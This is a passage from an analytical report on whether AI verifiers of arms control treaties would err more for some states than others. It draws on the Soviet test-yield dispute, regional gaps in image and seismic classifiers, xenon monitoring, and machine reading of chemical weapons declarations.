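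Even a perfectly calibrated formula would have put some legal tests over the 150-kiloton limit. If a state tests at exactly 150 kilotons, random error will push about half of its readings above the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that analysts who used a correction below 0.35 found about 10 apparent violations among more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974. They found about as many when they applied the same method to American tests. Statisticians at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons and had no obvious interest in clearing the Soviet Union, concluded that the overall pattern fitted a limit of 150 kilotons.

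The growth of Soviet tests after the first two years was weaker evidence that they exceeded the limit than it looked, because that conclusion assumed the early tests had already reached it. Test sizes at the Kazakh site had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty. The Soviet Union may also have moved its larger tests from Novaya Zemlya to the Kazakh site.

Van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton test like Barker's had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or below, and was equally likely to be measured above 600. A government planning to cheat could not count on a low measurement, least of all over a series of tests. This argument applies only to random error. A bias acts in the same direction every time, so a state that knew of one in its favor could exploit it.

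Some Soviet tests may still have slightly exceeded the 150-kiloton limit. Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated a mean of about 175 kilotons for five of the largest. They suspected that the properties of the rock or a slight error in the formula explained the high figure, and they saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. Their evidence is much stronger against repeated tests at twice the limit than against an excess of a few kilotons.

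The government raised its correction several times as scientific panels pressed it to do so. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia, told Congress in May 1986 that the correction had recently moved close to what Evernden had proposed in 1977. His testimony was censored, and this account of it relies on how Evernden and Marsh filled the gaps. The accusations nevertheless continued for years. An official report did not soften the wording until February 1990, when it said that "past evidence suggested" tests above the limit.

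Van der Vink and Paine blame politics for the delay. They say the administration opposed a complete test ban and found doubts about verification useful. They were not neutral, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations near the Soviet site, and van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so their account and that study are not independent. But they quote Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, who wrote in 1988 that some in the government welcomed the limits of the administration's preferred measuring technique because talks about it would hold off a full ban.

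### The joint experiment of 1988

The treaty required each side, on ratification, to give the other the yields of two tests from every geologically distinct testing area, which would have let each calibrate its formula for the other's rock. The Senate delayed ratification partly because it doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests well enough. The yields would have improved those measurements, but because of the delay the two sides did not exchange them until June 1988.

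Trust was also in question, because the original treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields the other declared. If the Soviet Union had declared a 150-kiloton calibration explosion as 75 kilotons, the American formula would have halved its yield estimates for later Soviet tests.

The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields on site with a technique called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a second hole, drilled about ten meters from the one that holds the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up and short-circuits it. The speed at which the cable shortens gives the speed of the shock wave, which is higher for a larger explosion. The administration claimed an accuracy of a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. But an error of one meter in the distance to the bomb changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons for a test near the limit.

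In the Joint Verification Experiment, each side measured one nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The American explosion, Kearsarge, was in Nevada in August 1988, and the Soviet one was at Semipalatinsk that September. According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX measured Kearsarge at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the treaty's limit, while distant Soviet seismometers put it at 140. American officials thus saw a legal test measured as a violation, and the State Department declared that it had complied with the treaty. The two measurements differed by less than CORRTEX's claimed margin of error, so a single explosion could not show which method was better.

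The US government refused to release the yield of the Soviet explosion or the yields Moscow had supplied for five earlier tests, although, according to a sworn deposition in a later lawsuit, Soviet negotiators had suggested publishing the joint results. Outside scientists were able to check seismic estimates after a Soviet journal printed the yields of many past explosions at Semipalatinsk in 1989. A seismic array in Norway had recorded four of the more recent ones, and its measurements of a different seismic wave, which travels through the Earth's crust, fitted the published yields to within a factor of 1.3. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the Office of Technology Assessment's judgment that calibrated seismic methods could match CORRTEX. The two governments agreed on new verification procedures, and the Senate unanimously approved the treaty in September 1990.

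### How far the case carries over to AI

An AI verifier trained mostly on one side's facilities could make the same kind of error. The case also suggests that examples from several countries help only if those countries differ in whatever causes the error, and the United States and France did not. It also gives a state that is falsely flagged too often a reason to supply data about itself, if its rival can check the data.

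The Nevada bias was unusually easy to correct, however, because it was close to a single number with a physical cause. Washington kept its constants secret, but anyone with seismometers could study the mantle. Soviet and American scientists could use the same waves to argue about whether the offset was 0.35 or 0.45. A neural network trained on State A's air bases has no comparable offset. It may raise false alarms about State B's hangars in snow, miss launchers under a certain kind of roof, and do well everywhere else. Subtracting a constant from all of State B's scores would reduce the false alarms but cause the network to miss more launchers.

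Even the seismic bias was not perfectly uniform. It differed between Novaya Zemlya and Semipalatinsk, and the two formulas from Khalturin and colleagues imply that it shrank from 0.53 units at one kiloton to 0.40 at 150 kilotons. Ringdal (1989) compared two explosions with published yields in different parts of the Shagan River area and found a relative bias of 0.13 units, enough to change a yield estimate by nearly half. But seismologists could map these differences and knew why they arose, while nobody can yet describe how a large neural network's errors vary and be confident that the description is complete.

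Calibration also lasts longer for rock than for software. The mantle under Kazakhstan will not change on any timescale that matters to a treaty, so data from old explosions stay useful. Peacock (2026), in *Magnitude-yield relation for Soviet Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, fitted a new formula to blasts that the Soviet Union set off decades ago. A joint experiment could measure an AI verifier's errors too, but the result would apply only to the version of the software and the kinds of facility tested. Retraining the software or encountering a new type of shelter could change the errors.

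## How large are the gaps in image recognition?

Satellite-image models are often 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate in their worst region than overall. Face-recognition algorithms have falsely matched people from some countries 10 to more than 100 times as often as people from others. These gaps were measured in systems that map crops, classify buildings or compare faces. No published study appears to compare errors across countries for a detector of missile sites, nuclear facilities or data centers.

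### Earth-observation models across regions

Many recent satellite systems start from a general-purpose Earth-observation model, which first learns from a huge archive of unlabeled images. Developers then adapt the model to a specific task using a much smaller set of labeled images. In 2026 tests, the adapted models worked better in some places than in others, even though the archive covers much of the world.

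*Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (2026) tested one of these models on farmland in three continents. The model lost about as much accuracy between regions as older methods had, so its general training had not removed the gap. Much of the loss occurred because the images came from a time of year that suited the growing season in some places but not in others, and two sites within Brazil showed the same contrast. A verifier could have a similar problem with military calendars. If State A's units exercise in summer and State B's in winter, images from the same month show one army in the field and the other in its garrisons. Choosing better dates would cost much less than collecting new training data.

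Gaps inside one country can be just as wide. *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models for Agriculture Applications* (2026) compared how well three models detected changes in American cropland, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses real changes or reports false ones. Two models scored above 83 in Minnesota. In California, one of those two scored 18.7 and the third model scored only 27.0. The same regions were hard for every model, which suggests that the difficulty came from the places rather than from a particular model's design. A single score for the whole United States would hide these regional differences. Similarly, a treaty verifier could have equal national error rates for two states but do badly at one state's desert bases.

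*FairRSFM* (2026) grouped test images by biome, such as temperate forest or desert, and found large differences between biomes in three models with strong average classification scores. In two of the four datasets, the smallest groups had only 25 and 14 test images, so one mistake changes the group's accuracy by 4 or 7 percentage points, respectively.

On some tasks, models work well in regions they were not trained on. *Assessing the value of Geo-Foundational Models for Flood Inundation Mapping* (2025) held out each of five regions in turn and tested models on the held-out region. The score was the overlap between the predicted and real flood areas, divided by the total area that either covers. With sharp commercial optical images, a model called Clay averaged 0.72 across the regions and scored 0.69 in Ghana. The sensor made a much bigger difference, since Clay averaged only 0.51 with radar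 images. Floodwater probably varies less in appearance between countries than missile bases do, so this case is more hopeful than most.

A model's ranking at home is also a poor guide to its ranking abroad. *Do Satellites See Commuters?* (2026) trained satellite-image models to predict commuting from North American data, then applied them to the United Kingdom without any local census figures. AlphaEarth and SatCLIP scored about 0.51, while RemoteCLIP reached 0.39 and DINOv3 0.33, which sharply reversed their ranking in North America. One possible explanation is that RemoteCLIP, which also learned from text, was fitted too closely to American suburbs and freeways. Treaty parties who chose between two verifiers by testing them on State A's territory could likewise pick the one that does worse in State B.

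### The Functional Map of the World

Researchers have most often used a benchmark called Functional Map of the World. It contains satellite images from over 200 countries, which models must classify into 62 kinds of building or land use. These include nuclear power plants, construction sites and tunnel entrances, so the task is closer to verification than crop mapping is.

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for distribution shift, turned this benchmark into a standard measure of regional gaps. Models train on images from earlier years and are tested on later ones, and accuracy is reported for the worst region as well as overall. A standard model's worst-region accuracy fell by 26.0 points between the older and the newer images, and the worst region was Africa. To check how much of the drop came from the newer images being harder, the team trained another model on a mixture that included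 newer images. It scored 16.3 points higher than the original on the same test, so most of the drop came from the training data.

Africa supplied 2% of the benchmark's training images and 12% of its test images, while Europe supplied 45% of the training images, according to *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (Crasto and Rolf, 2025). On the benchmark, that paper tested a model built on a version of CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures on the web and has about 428 million parameters. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used ResNet-50, an older network with about 26 million.

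| Model and training | Overall accuracy | Worst region | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 46.7% | 30.7% | 16.0 points |
| ResNet-50, new method by Jiang and colleagues | 50.2% | 31.5% | 18.7 points |
| CLIP, standard training | 67.1% | 47.6% | 19.5 points |
| CLIP, best method by Crasto and Rolf | 66.6% | 55.8% | 10.8 points |

The larger model, CLIP, was better everywhere, but its gap was no smaller. With standard training, ResNet-50 erred 1.3 times as often in its worst region as overall (69.3% against 53.3%), and CLIP erred 1.6 times as often (52.4% against 32.9%). The comparison is rough because the two teams trained their models differently. Still, states might disagree about whether such an upgrade is an improvement, because a state in the worst region would suffer fewer errors under the larger model but have a stronger complaint about unequal treatment.

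Better training can have the same effect. Jiang and colleagues' method raised overall accuracy by 3.5 points but accuracy in the worst region by only 0.8 points, which is within the variation between training runs. The gap narrowed substantially only when Crasto and Rolf let CLIP use the place where each image was taken, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. Their model reached 55.8% accuracy in the worst region, the highest recorded at the time, but was still wrong on more than four in ten images there.

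Continents are crude units for a treaty, since Asia includes China, India and Japan. In *OT on the Map*, Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026) compared countries instead. They trained a model on each of 25 countries from the benchmark and measured how much less accurate it was in another country than a model trained there. The distance between two countries predicted this loss poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.24, where 1 would mean a perfect prediction of the order. A measure of how similar the places are, computed only from their coordinates using a model trained on photographs from around the world, reached 0.65. Parties to a treaty could use such a measure to guess in advance where a verifier would be less accurate. But it accounted for only about 41% of the variation in losses, so it could not replace a test.

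### How much of a gap comes from the training data?

Another test in the *WILDS* collection involves finding heads of wheat in photographs of fields. It separates the effect of missing training data from that of harder images unusually well. A detector trained on images from five European countries scored 77.1% on new European images but 51.2% on images from North America and Australia.

The team then put half of the non-European test images into the training set in place of the same number of other images, and tested on the remaining half. Local examples raised the score on that half from 49.6% to 63.3%, closing 13.7 points of its 27.5-point gap with the European images. The other 13.8 points remained at least partly because some of the fields were harder. In the pictures from Maricopa, Arizona, for example, strong contrast and overlapping leaves hid many of the wheat heads.

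The benefit of local examples also varied widely. They raised the score by about 1 point at a site in Saskatchewan and by 31 points in one set of pictures from Maricopa.

### Have larger models narrowed the gaps?

Advances in image recognition have generally reduced errors more reliably than they have narrowed the gaps between regions. *BELDE* (2026), a land-cover dataset for Europe, found that every family of models it tested lost accuracy when moved to another region. It concludes that geography limits performance more than model size does. The larger models were also more sensitive to the move.

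*GeoBS* (2025) offers some evidence to the contrary. It proposed scores for geographic bias and found them significantly lower for general-purpose models than for models built for one task. But of the two Earth-observation models it compared, CROMA was almost always more accurate than SatMAE and also much more biased.

Vision-language models, which handle pictures and text together, also perform unevenly across regions. Most tests measure how well they work out where an ordinary photograph was taken, which a verifier might need to do with a picture of a missile launcher on social media. *GeoBiaset* (2026), a survey of this work, cites one benchmark with differences of up to 42% between the best and worst regions, and research on South Korea in which the models' guesses skewed toward cities. In *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), all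 the models located landmarks most precisely in Europe and least precisely in South America and Oceania. However, ground photographs of famous places differ greatly from satellite images of air bases, and these results don't show how often such a model would raise a false alarm.

Any ranking of models is unreliable. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) reviewed 152 papers and found that their benchmarks differ in geographic coverage, image resolution and label quality, among other things, so the choice of benchmark can determine which model appears to be best. The satellite models with regional scores are also small compared with the leading commercial systems of late 2026, which might do better.

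### Detectors of missile sites and nuclear facilities

The public system most similar to an arms control verifier searches for surface-to-air missile sites. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (*Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, 2020) trained it on 101 sites in China and tested it on about 90,000 square kilometers of the country's southeast that they had excluded from the training data.

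The first pass produced 354 candidates, including all 16 known sites. Its predictive value was therefore about 4.5%, although the detector had classified more than 99% of images correctly in earlier trials. The system then looked for launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles at each candidate, which removed more than 85% of the errors and kept all 16 sites. Analysts had taken only 42 minutes to check a longer list of about 2,100 candidates from an older version. For a task like this one, a false alarm rate several times higher in another country would add a few hours of work, provided that analysts can settle each case from an image.

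The miss rate is harder to judge. A detector that misses one site in ten would still find all 16 about 19% of the time, and the count would omit any site that both the analysts and the software missed.

Cannaday and colleagues tested their system only within China, and it might do worse elsewhere. For example, it groups detections using a radius of 32 meters because that is about half the usual distance between launch pads at Chinese sites. If another army spaces its pads differently, the software might merge two pads into one or count one pad twice. A developer could easily change the radius, but the network may have learned other features of Chinese sites that nobody has documented.

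For nuclear sites, Han, Ha and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets for nuclear nonproliferation and counter-proliferation* that their building-extraction software worked well on images of facilities from various sources, but that is not a comparison between countries. In *Detection via Persistence*, Smartt, Lee and colleagues (2019) at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, planned a test closer to such a comparison. With nuclear safeguards in mind, they intended to train a network on one type of terrain and test it in parts of the world with different ground cover. The paper gives no results from this test.

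### Data centers

An agreement to limit the training of powerful AI systems would need a way to find large data centers, and satellites are one option. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a facility with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts. The paper cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above that size worldwide. The estimate is probably too low, because the underlying records omit Chinese facilities and companies' private data centers.

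American records are much richer. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) lists 403 very large data centers in the contiguous United States. Its team checked candidates by eye in satellite and aerial images, looking at building shape, campus layout and nearby electrical equipment.

This gap is in the lists of confirmed data centers, and nobody has measured how it affects a detector's error rates. It would affect both training and testing. For training, a developer could draw hundreds of confirmed examples from the American list. In testing, if the detector flagged an unlisted building in China, testers could not easily tell whether it was a false alarm or a data center missing from the list.

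Estimating a facility's size would be harder still. Where the American list lacked a site's power capacity, the team estimated it with a machine-learning model, which was off by about 8 megawatts on average. This error hardly matters for a campus that draws several hundred megawatts, but near a limit of 10 megawatts it could make a legal site appear to exceed the limit or an illegal one appear to comply. The team's data also include each site's American grid area, which a Chinese site does not have.

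### Face recognition and the developer's country

The clearest evidence that it matters who built a system comes from face recognition. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a test of 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. An algorithm makes a false match when it matches photographs of two different people as if they were the same person, which corresponds to a verifier's false alarm.

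With good-quality photographs from applications for immigration benefits, false match rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. Across all the groups NIST compared, the rates often differed by factors of 10 to more than 100. Rates of the opposite error, failing to match two photographs of the same person, usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

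Some algorithms from Chinese developers reversed the pattern for East Asian faces and had low false match rates on them. Every algorithm received the same photographs, so if something about the pictures or the faces had made East Asians harder to tell apart, the Chinese algorithms should also have had high false match rates. The difference must come from how the developers built their systems, most likely from the faces they used for training. NIST did not examine the training data, so it could not confirm this. Patrick Grother, who led the study, called the result an encouraging sign that more diverse training data might produce fairer outcomes.

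NIST still tests new algorithms and publishes their false match rates by region, age and sex. The 2019 factors were measured on software that is now seven years old, so they are better evidence of how wide a gap can become than of how current products perform.

The factors were much larger than anything in the satellite tests, partly because operators of face recognition set the threshold so high that false matches are very rare. That far out in the tail of a bell-shaped curve, a small shift has a large proportional effect on the error rate. In the earlier example of two states under one threshold, moving State B's compliant sites up by half a standard deviation roughly tripled its false alarm rate, from 2.3% to 6.7%. If the threshold instead allowed only one false alarm in 10,000 cases, the same shift would multiply the rate by more than six, and a shift of 1.4 standard deviations would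 multiply it by about 100.

An AI verifier that scans a whole country would also need a very high threshold, or false alarms would overwhelm its operators. Its false alarm rates would then be so low that they could differ by a large factor between two states even if its accuracy in both were nearly the same. For example, if the rates were 0.01% and 0.1%, its accuracy on compliant sites would be 99.99% and 99.9%, but the second state would face ten times as many false accusations per compliant site.

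The reversal for Chinese algorithms presumably occurred because their developers had more pictures of faces from home. Military developers often collect pictures of their rivals' equipment instead, as with MSTAR, so a verifier built in State A might recognize State B's weapons more accurately than State A's.

### What carries over to a treaty verifier

An untested verifier would probably have unequal error rates, since gaps appear in these tests across many tasks and types of model. The tests are much less useful for predicting how large the gap would be or which state it would harm.

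One obstacle to measuring the gaps is that accuracy combines false alarms and misses, which harm different states. *Open-access model for detecting openly dumped dispersed municipal solid waste* (2026) is a rare paper that reports the two separately for each place. It tested a detector of dumped waste on drone images from several African countries. The detector was right in 27 of 30 cases at each of two sites, one in Bouaké, Côte d'Ivoire, and the other in Kampala, Uganda. It raised one false alarm and missed two dumps in Bouaké, while in Kampala it raised no false alarms and missed three. Thirty cases per site are too few to establish a real difference, but the example shows how the mix of errors can differ between places even when accuracy is the same. A treaty test would need to report both kinds of error for each place, using far more cases.

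Image recognition models do worst on African images in the Functional Map of the World, which has few training images from Africa. Any gap between the United States, Russia and China would depend more on military images, which are scarce for other reasons. A verifier of missile launchers could therefore have very different error rates across those three countries even if a civilian benchmark showed almost no difference.

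Finally, nobody hides wheat or floodwater from a satellite, but a government that wants to cheat can study which sites the verifier recognizes poorly and put its violations there. The miss rate would then be higher than in a test on ordinary images, and it would increase most in the state where the verifier had the most weaknesses.

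## How large are the gaps in sensor signals and documents?

The seismic network that monitors the nuclear test ban can detect smaller explosions in the northern hemisphere than in the southern, by a factor of about 2.5 on average. This gap comes from the sensors, but training a machine learning classifier can add another. One classifier distinguished earthquakes from explosions with about 95% accuracy in the province where it was trained, but with only 86% to 88% accuracy elsewhere. Differences in language and format could also make AI that reads treaty documents less accurate for some states, but no error rates by state or language appear to be public for such a system.

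### The smallest explosion the network can detect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but its International Monitoring System (IMS) already operates around the world. The system's detection limit at a location is the smallest magnitude that at least three of its primary seismic stations would detect with 90% probability. Kværna (2019), in *Near real-time monitoring of the IMS event detection capability*, put the average limit between 3.1 and 3.4 for the northern hemisphere and between 3.4 and 3.7 for the southern.

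The Semipalatinsk and Nevada formulas from the dispute over Soviet test yields turn these magnitudes into approximate yields, in tons of TNT:

| Magnitude | Yield on cold rock (Semipalatinsk formula) | Yield on hot rock (Nevada formula) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 16 tons | 100 tons |
| 3.4 | 40 tons | 230 tons |
| 3.7 | 100 tons | 540 tons |
| 4.0 | 250 tons | 1,260 tons |

A difference of 0.3 magnitude units multiplies the yield by 2.3 to 2.5. The rock matters more, since an explosion of any given magnitude in the table is five or six times as large in Nevada as at Semipalatinsk. If two states had the same detection limit in magnitude, the one on hot rock like Nevada's could therefore carry out a much larger test undetected. The yields in the table are rough because the formulas are based mostly on bigger explosions.

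All nine nuclear-armed states lie mainly in the northern hemisphere, so the gap between hemispheres matters less for comparing them than it would for detecting a secret test at a remote southern site.

In *Empirical Evaluation of the International Monitoring Systems Detection Capability*, Pennington and Price compared the earthquakes each station had detected with a fuller global catalog to work out how often the station missed events of each size at each distance. They estimated that the network has a 90% chance of detecting events of magnitude 4.0 and above in most of the world. That limit is at least 0.3 units higher than Kværna's averages, so the estimate depends as much on the method as on the hemisphere. Pennington and Price call their estimate conservative because analysts leave many detections out of the published bulletins. *Capability of the IMS Seismic Network in 2013* (2017) used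 the background noise at each station and also estimated a limit of about 4.0, with a clear difference between north and south.

The limit also changes from hour to hour. Kværna, Johansen and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Event Detection Assessment of the International Monitoring System*, show that a magnitude 6.5 earthquake near the Arctic island of Jan Mayen raised the limit at four former test sites for about half an hour. After the magnitude 8.8 Kamchatka earthquake of July 2025, the network was less sensitive for several hours. Station outages also raise the limit, which could tempt a state to let the stations on its territory fail. But governments that have signed the treaty can now use a web tool to look up the limit for any place and period and see which stations were sending data. If one government accuses another of a secret test, both can check how large an explosion the network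 could have missed.

### Xenon from medical isotopes

Seismic waves alone cannot prove that an explosion was nuclear, so the network also samples the air for radioactive xenon. This gas may be the only radioactive trace that escapes from a well-sealed underground test. Plants that make isotopes for medical imaging also release it and are the largest source of the worldwide background.

*Medical isotope production, research reactors and their contribution* (Hoffman and Berg, 2018) explains why analysts can confuse xenon from medical isotope production with xenon from a nuclear explosion. Four radioactive forms of xenon have half-lives from 9 hours to 12 days, and the ratios between them help to identify the source. Fuel stays in a power reactor for more than a year, which gives its xenon quite different ratios from a bomb's. But isotope producers irradiate uranium for only five to seven days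 and then dissolve it, which frees the xenon. If they vent the gas promptly, its ratios resemble those from a nuclear explosion.

The Chalk River site in Canada, once the world's largest isotope producer, dissolved uranium two or three times a week until October 2016. Its research reactor kept running afterwards. Hoffman and Berg found that many air samples from nearby Ottawa still fell on the explosion side of the usual screening line after isotope production ended. They concluded that screening by xenon ratios alone would cause many false positives near such reactors, but did not calculate a false alarm rate. They counted 124 high-flux research reactors worldwide, so the problem could arise in many places, depending on how each reactor is used and whether its xenon reaches the air.

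The xenon background can also shift from one country to another. While Chalk River was completely shut down, xenon levels rose at stations in Germany and Sweden, probably because a Belgian producer increased its output. A verifier that used earlier years as its baseline might then have raised more false alarms in Europe, even though every state there was complying.

Civilian xenon can also hide a violation. *Source localisation and its uncertainty quantification after the third DPRK nuclear test*, a study of North Korea's 2013 test, notes that it is hard to estimate how much of the xenon in any one sample came from civilian sources. If operators ignore weak signals near an isotope plant, they get fewer false alarms there but miss more violations. Wind may also carry a plant's xenon to a station in a neighboring country that has no such plant.

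### Classifiers of earthquakes and explosions

The sensor gaps described so far would exist even if people read every signal. A machine-learning classifier can add its own errors when it labels a detected signal as an earthquake or an explosion.

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination*, trained neural networks on recordings from Nevada, Wyoming, Washington and California. They measured performance as the probability that a randomly chosen explosion would score higher than a randomly chosen earthquake. A network reached 0.99 in the regions that supplied its training data but did significantly worse in a region outside its training data.

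A much simpler method uses the ratio of P to S waves. Explosions produce relatively strong P waves and weak S waves, which shake the ground sideways. The ratio scored only 0.872 in the familiar regions but performed nearly as well in the new one. When Kong and colleagues held out each of the four regions in turn, a model that combined this ratio with the neural network did best in all four.

The ratio is a crude test by itself. In the data from Kong, Walter and colleagues' *Evaluating Physics Informed Neural Network Performance for Seismic Discrimination* (2024), a single station that raised an alarm at every ratio above 1 would falsely flag about 10% of earthquake recordings and miss about 35% of explosion recordings. The team also penalized a neural network during training whenever it disagreed with this rule, but that did not consistently help in new regions because the rule was wrong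 for about a quarter of the recordings.

In *Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Earthquake and Explosion Classification*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on more than 28,000 events from Fujian province, China. It was 94.9% accurate from single stations on new events in Fujian, but 85.9% accurate in Shandong, also in China, and 87.9% accurate in Utah. If those last two figures are also for single stations, errors were 2.8 times as common in Shandong as in Fujian and 2.4 times as common in Utah. The classifier therefore lost less accuracy in another country than in another province of the same country.

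Averaging the results from several stations raised accuracy in Fujian to 98.8%. But extra stations, like repeated satellite passes, help little if their errors are the same.

An apparent regional gap may also come from differences in how people use explosives. Rathnayaka, Maguire and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Versus P/S Amplitude Ratios in Low-Yield Seismic Event Discrimination*, tested a classifier trained on American data on earthquakes and mine blasts at Kiruna, in northern Sweden. It was less than 90% accurate, while the same approach reached at least 90% when trained on local data. But the American explosions were single charges near the surface, while the Kiruna miners set off charges in rapid sequence 800 to 900 meters underground. The test could not show whether the lower accuracy came from differences in rock or in blasting. A treaty verifier could face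 the same ambiguity if mines in two states blasted differently.

Classifiers trained on actual nuclear tests have transferred better. *Global nuclear blast discrimination using a convolutional neural network* describes one that identified over 95% of signals in its validation data and worked well on North Korea's six tests, which its developers had kept out of the training set. Barama and Kong (2025), in *Global and Regional Explosion Discrimination*, adapted this model to stations closer to the explosion. Accuracy was around 90%, slightly lower than at long range because nearby recordings vary more, but the model still performed reliably on tests at new locations. Nuclear tests also differ from one another less than mine blasts do, which may partly explain the success.

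A shortage of known explosions can cause a gap even when a classifier is not moved to a new region. In *Machine-Learning Event Classification*, Jemberie (2025) adapted an image-recognition network to events in northeastern China, close to the North Korean test site. Jemberie assumed that the deep events were earthquakes and the much rarer shallow ones were explosions. The network correctly identified 83% of the deep events and 62% of the shallow ones, which implies a false alarm rate of 17% and a miss rate of 38%. However, some of the shallow events may have been earthquakes, so both rates are uncertain.

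### Telling a training gap from a sensor gap

The effects of poor sensor coverage can be mistaken for those of poor training, because distant stations record weaker signals. In *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (2025), a study of the Pacific Northwest, classifiers became much less confident when a signal was weak or had traveled more than 60 kilometers. A verifier could therefore have a higher error rate for a state with few stations nearby, even if that state supplied plenty of training examples.

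One way to separate the causes is to compare signals of similar strength recorded at similar distances. *Physics-Aware Machine Learning for Seismic and Volcanic Signal Interpretation* (2026) recommends reporting results this way and testing on regions left out of training. If the gap disappears among comparable signals, the sensors are the likely cause. If it remains, the cause may be the training data or a real difference between the events.

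A region with few examples need not have the higher error rate, provided that it supplies enough of them to adjust a classifier trained elsewhere. In *Deep learning and transfer learning of earthquake and quarry-blast discrimination*, Zhu, Fang and colleagues trained a classifier in southern California, where data were plentiful, and then adjusted it with a much smaller dataset from eastern Kentucky. Its single-station accuracy was 91.97% in California and 97.35% in Kentucky. The adjusted classifier also outperformed one trained on the Kentucky data alone.

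Other results are harder to interpret. In *Reliable Real-time Seismic Signal/Noise Discrimination with Machine Learning* (2019), a network that separated earthquakes from background noise missed 1.45% of earthquakes in southern California and 0.34% in Japan. The Californian rate may have been about four times as high because Japan supplied 70% of the earthquake data, or because the Japanese recordings were cleaner.

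The two causes can reinforce each other. Abdel Rehem and Arora found in *Survey in Deep Learning Approaches for Local to Teleseismic Earthquake Detection* that three well-known detectors trained on local events did clearly worse at longer distances. For a state far from most stations, the signals would be weaker and the detector would have been trained mainly on strong ones.

Suppose that sensors pick up 90% of small explosions in State A and 60% in State B, and that a classifier recognizes 95% of the detected ones in State A and 85% in State B. The overall detection probability is the product of the two:

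State A: 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%

State B: 0.60 × 0.85 = 51%

If retraining made the classifier equally good in both states, State B's detection probability would rise only to 57%. Most of the gap in these invented figures comes from the sensors, and only more or better stations could close that part.

### AI for chemical weapons declarations

Documents pose a different problem, because the monitored state writes the evidence itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states regularly declare relevant chemicals and facilities to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). According to OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of its scientific advisers, these declarations arrive in six languages and range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Nearly a third of the roughly 90 states that submit them use non-standard formats, and some pages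 are handwritten. Staff have to type in the data from all of these by hand, and the archives hold many older papers that nobody has digitized.

The advisers propose an AI system that would turn each declaration into machine-readable text, translate it into English where necessary, and extract its contents into a searchable database. This would make it easier to find transfer discrepancies, which arise when one state's declared exports of a chemical do not match its partner's declared imports. The proposal draws on the experience of the IAEA, which has begun developing similar tools for nuclear safeguards reports. Germany told the OPCW's Executive Council in March that it welcomed the report and the creation of a post for an AI adviser (Korczynski, 2026, *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*).

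Human review would go further here than in most of the image systems. An expert would check and approve every extracted record, not only those that triggered an alarm. People professionally proficient in both languages would validate translations. The software would have to preserve each declaration exactly as the state submitted it, including typing errors. An audit trail would show whether a later mistake came from the AI or from a person. The advisers want to begin with a small pilot and test the system against documents with known contents. If its error rate exceeded a set limit, staff would carry out a systematic review.

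The report says much less about bias. It calls for representative data without harmful biases, and for training staff not to rely too heavily on biased or unstable models. It also warns that the quality of states' data may vary because their technical resources differ. But its chapter on declarations does not ask for separate error rates for each language or state.

### How a misread comma becomes a discrepancy

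Suppose State A ships a small amount of thiodiglycol to State B. Ink makers use this chemical, but it can also be used to make mustard gas, so both states declare the shipment.

1. State A declares in English that it exported "1.250 t", meaning one and a quarter metric tons.
2. State B declares the import in Russian as "1,250 т", because Russian uses a comma as the decimal mark.
3. The software recognizes every character correctly but takes the comma for a thousands separator. It stores 1,250 metric tons.
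4. A second program compares the two records. State B now appears to have received a thousand times as much as State A sent.
5. The system flags a transfer discrepancy, although both declarations were correct.

A careful reviewer would probably notice such an absurd figure. Errors with chemical names could be harder to spot. The advisers point out that the same compound may have different names across languages and naming conventions. If State B calls the chemical bis(2-hydroxyethyl) sulfide and the software fails to recognize it as thiodiglycol, that single error creates two apparent inconsistencies, a missing import and an unexplained substance.

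An error can also hide a real discrepancy. If State A exported 7 tons and State B declared only 1, software that misread a smudged 1 as a 7 would find a match. Only the reviewer who approved the record could have caught the mistake.

These examples also show why it can be hard to assign an error rate to a single state. The software misreads State B's document, but the resulting discrepancy raises questions about State A as well. A country could face false alarms mainly because its trading partners write in a language the software handles badly.

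Small differences in reading accuracy add up over a long document. If a declaration has n entries and the software misreads each independently with probability e, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

In a declaration with 200 entries, an error rate of 0.1% per entry gives an 18% chance of at least one misread entry, and a rate of 0.5% gives a 63% chance. States with large chemical industries would face more errors simply because their declarations are longer. Not every misread entry would cause an alarm, but each could give reviewers extra work.

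### Language and a single error limit

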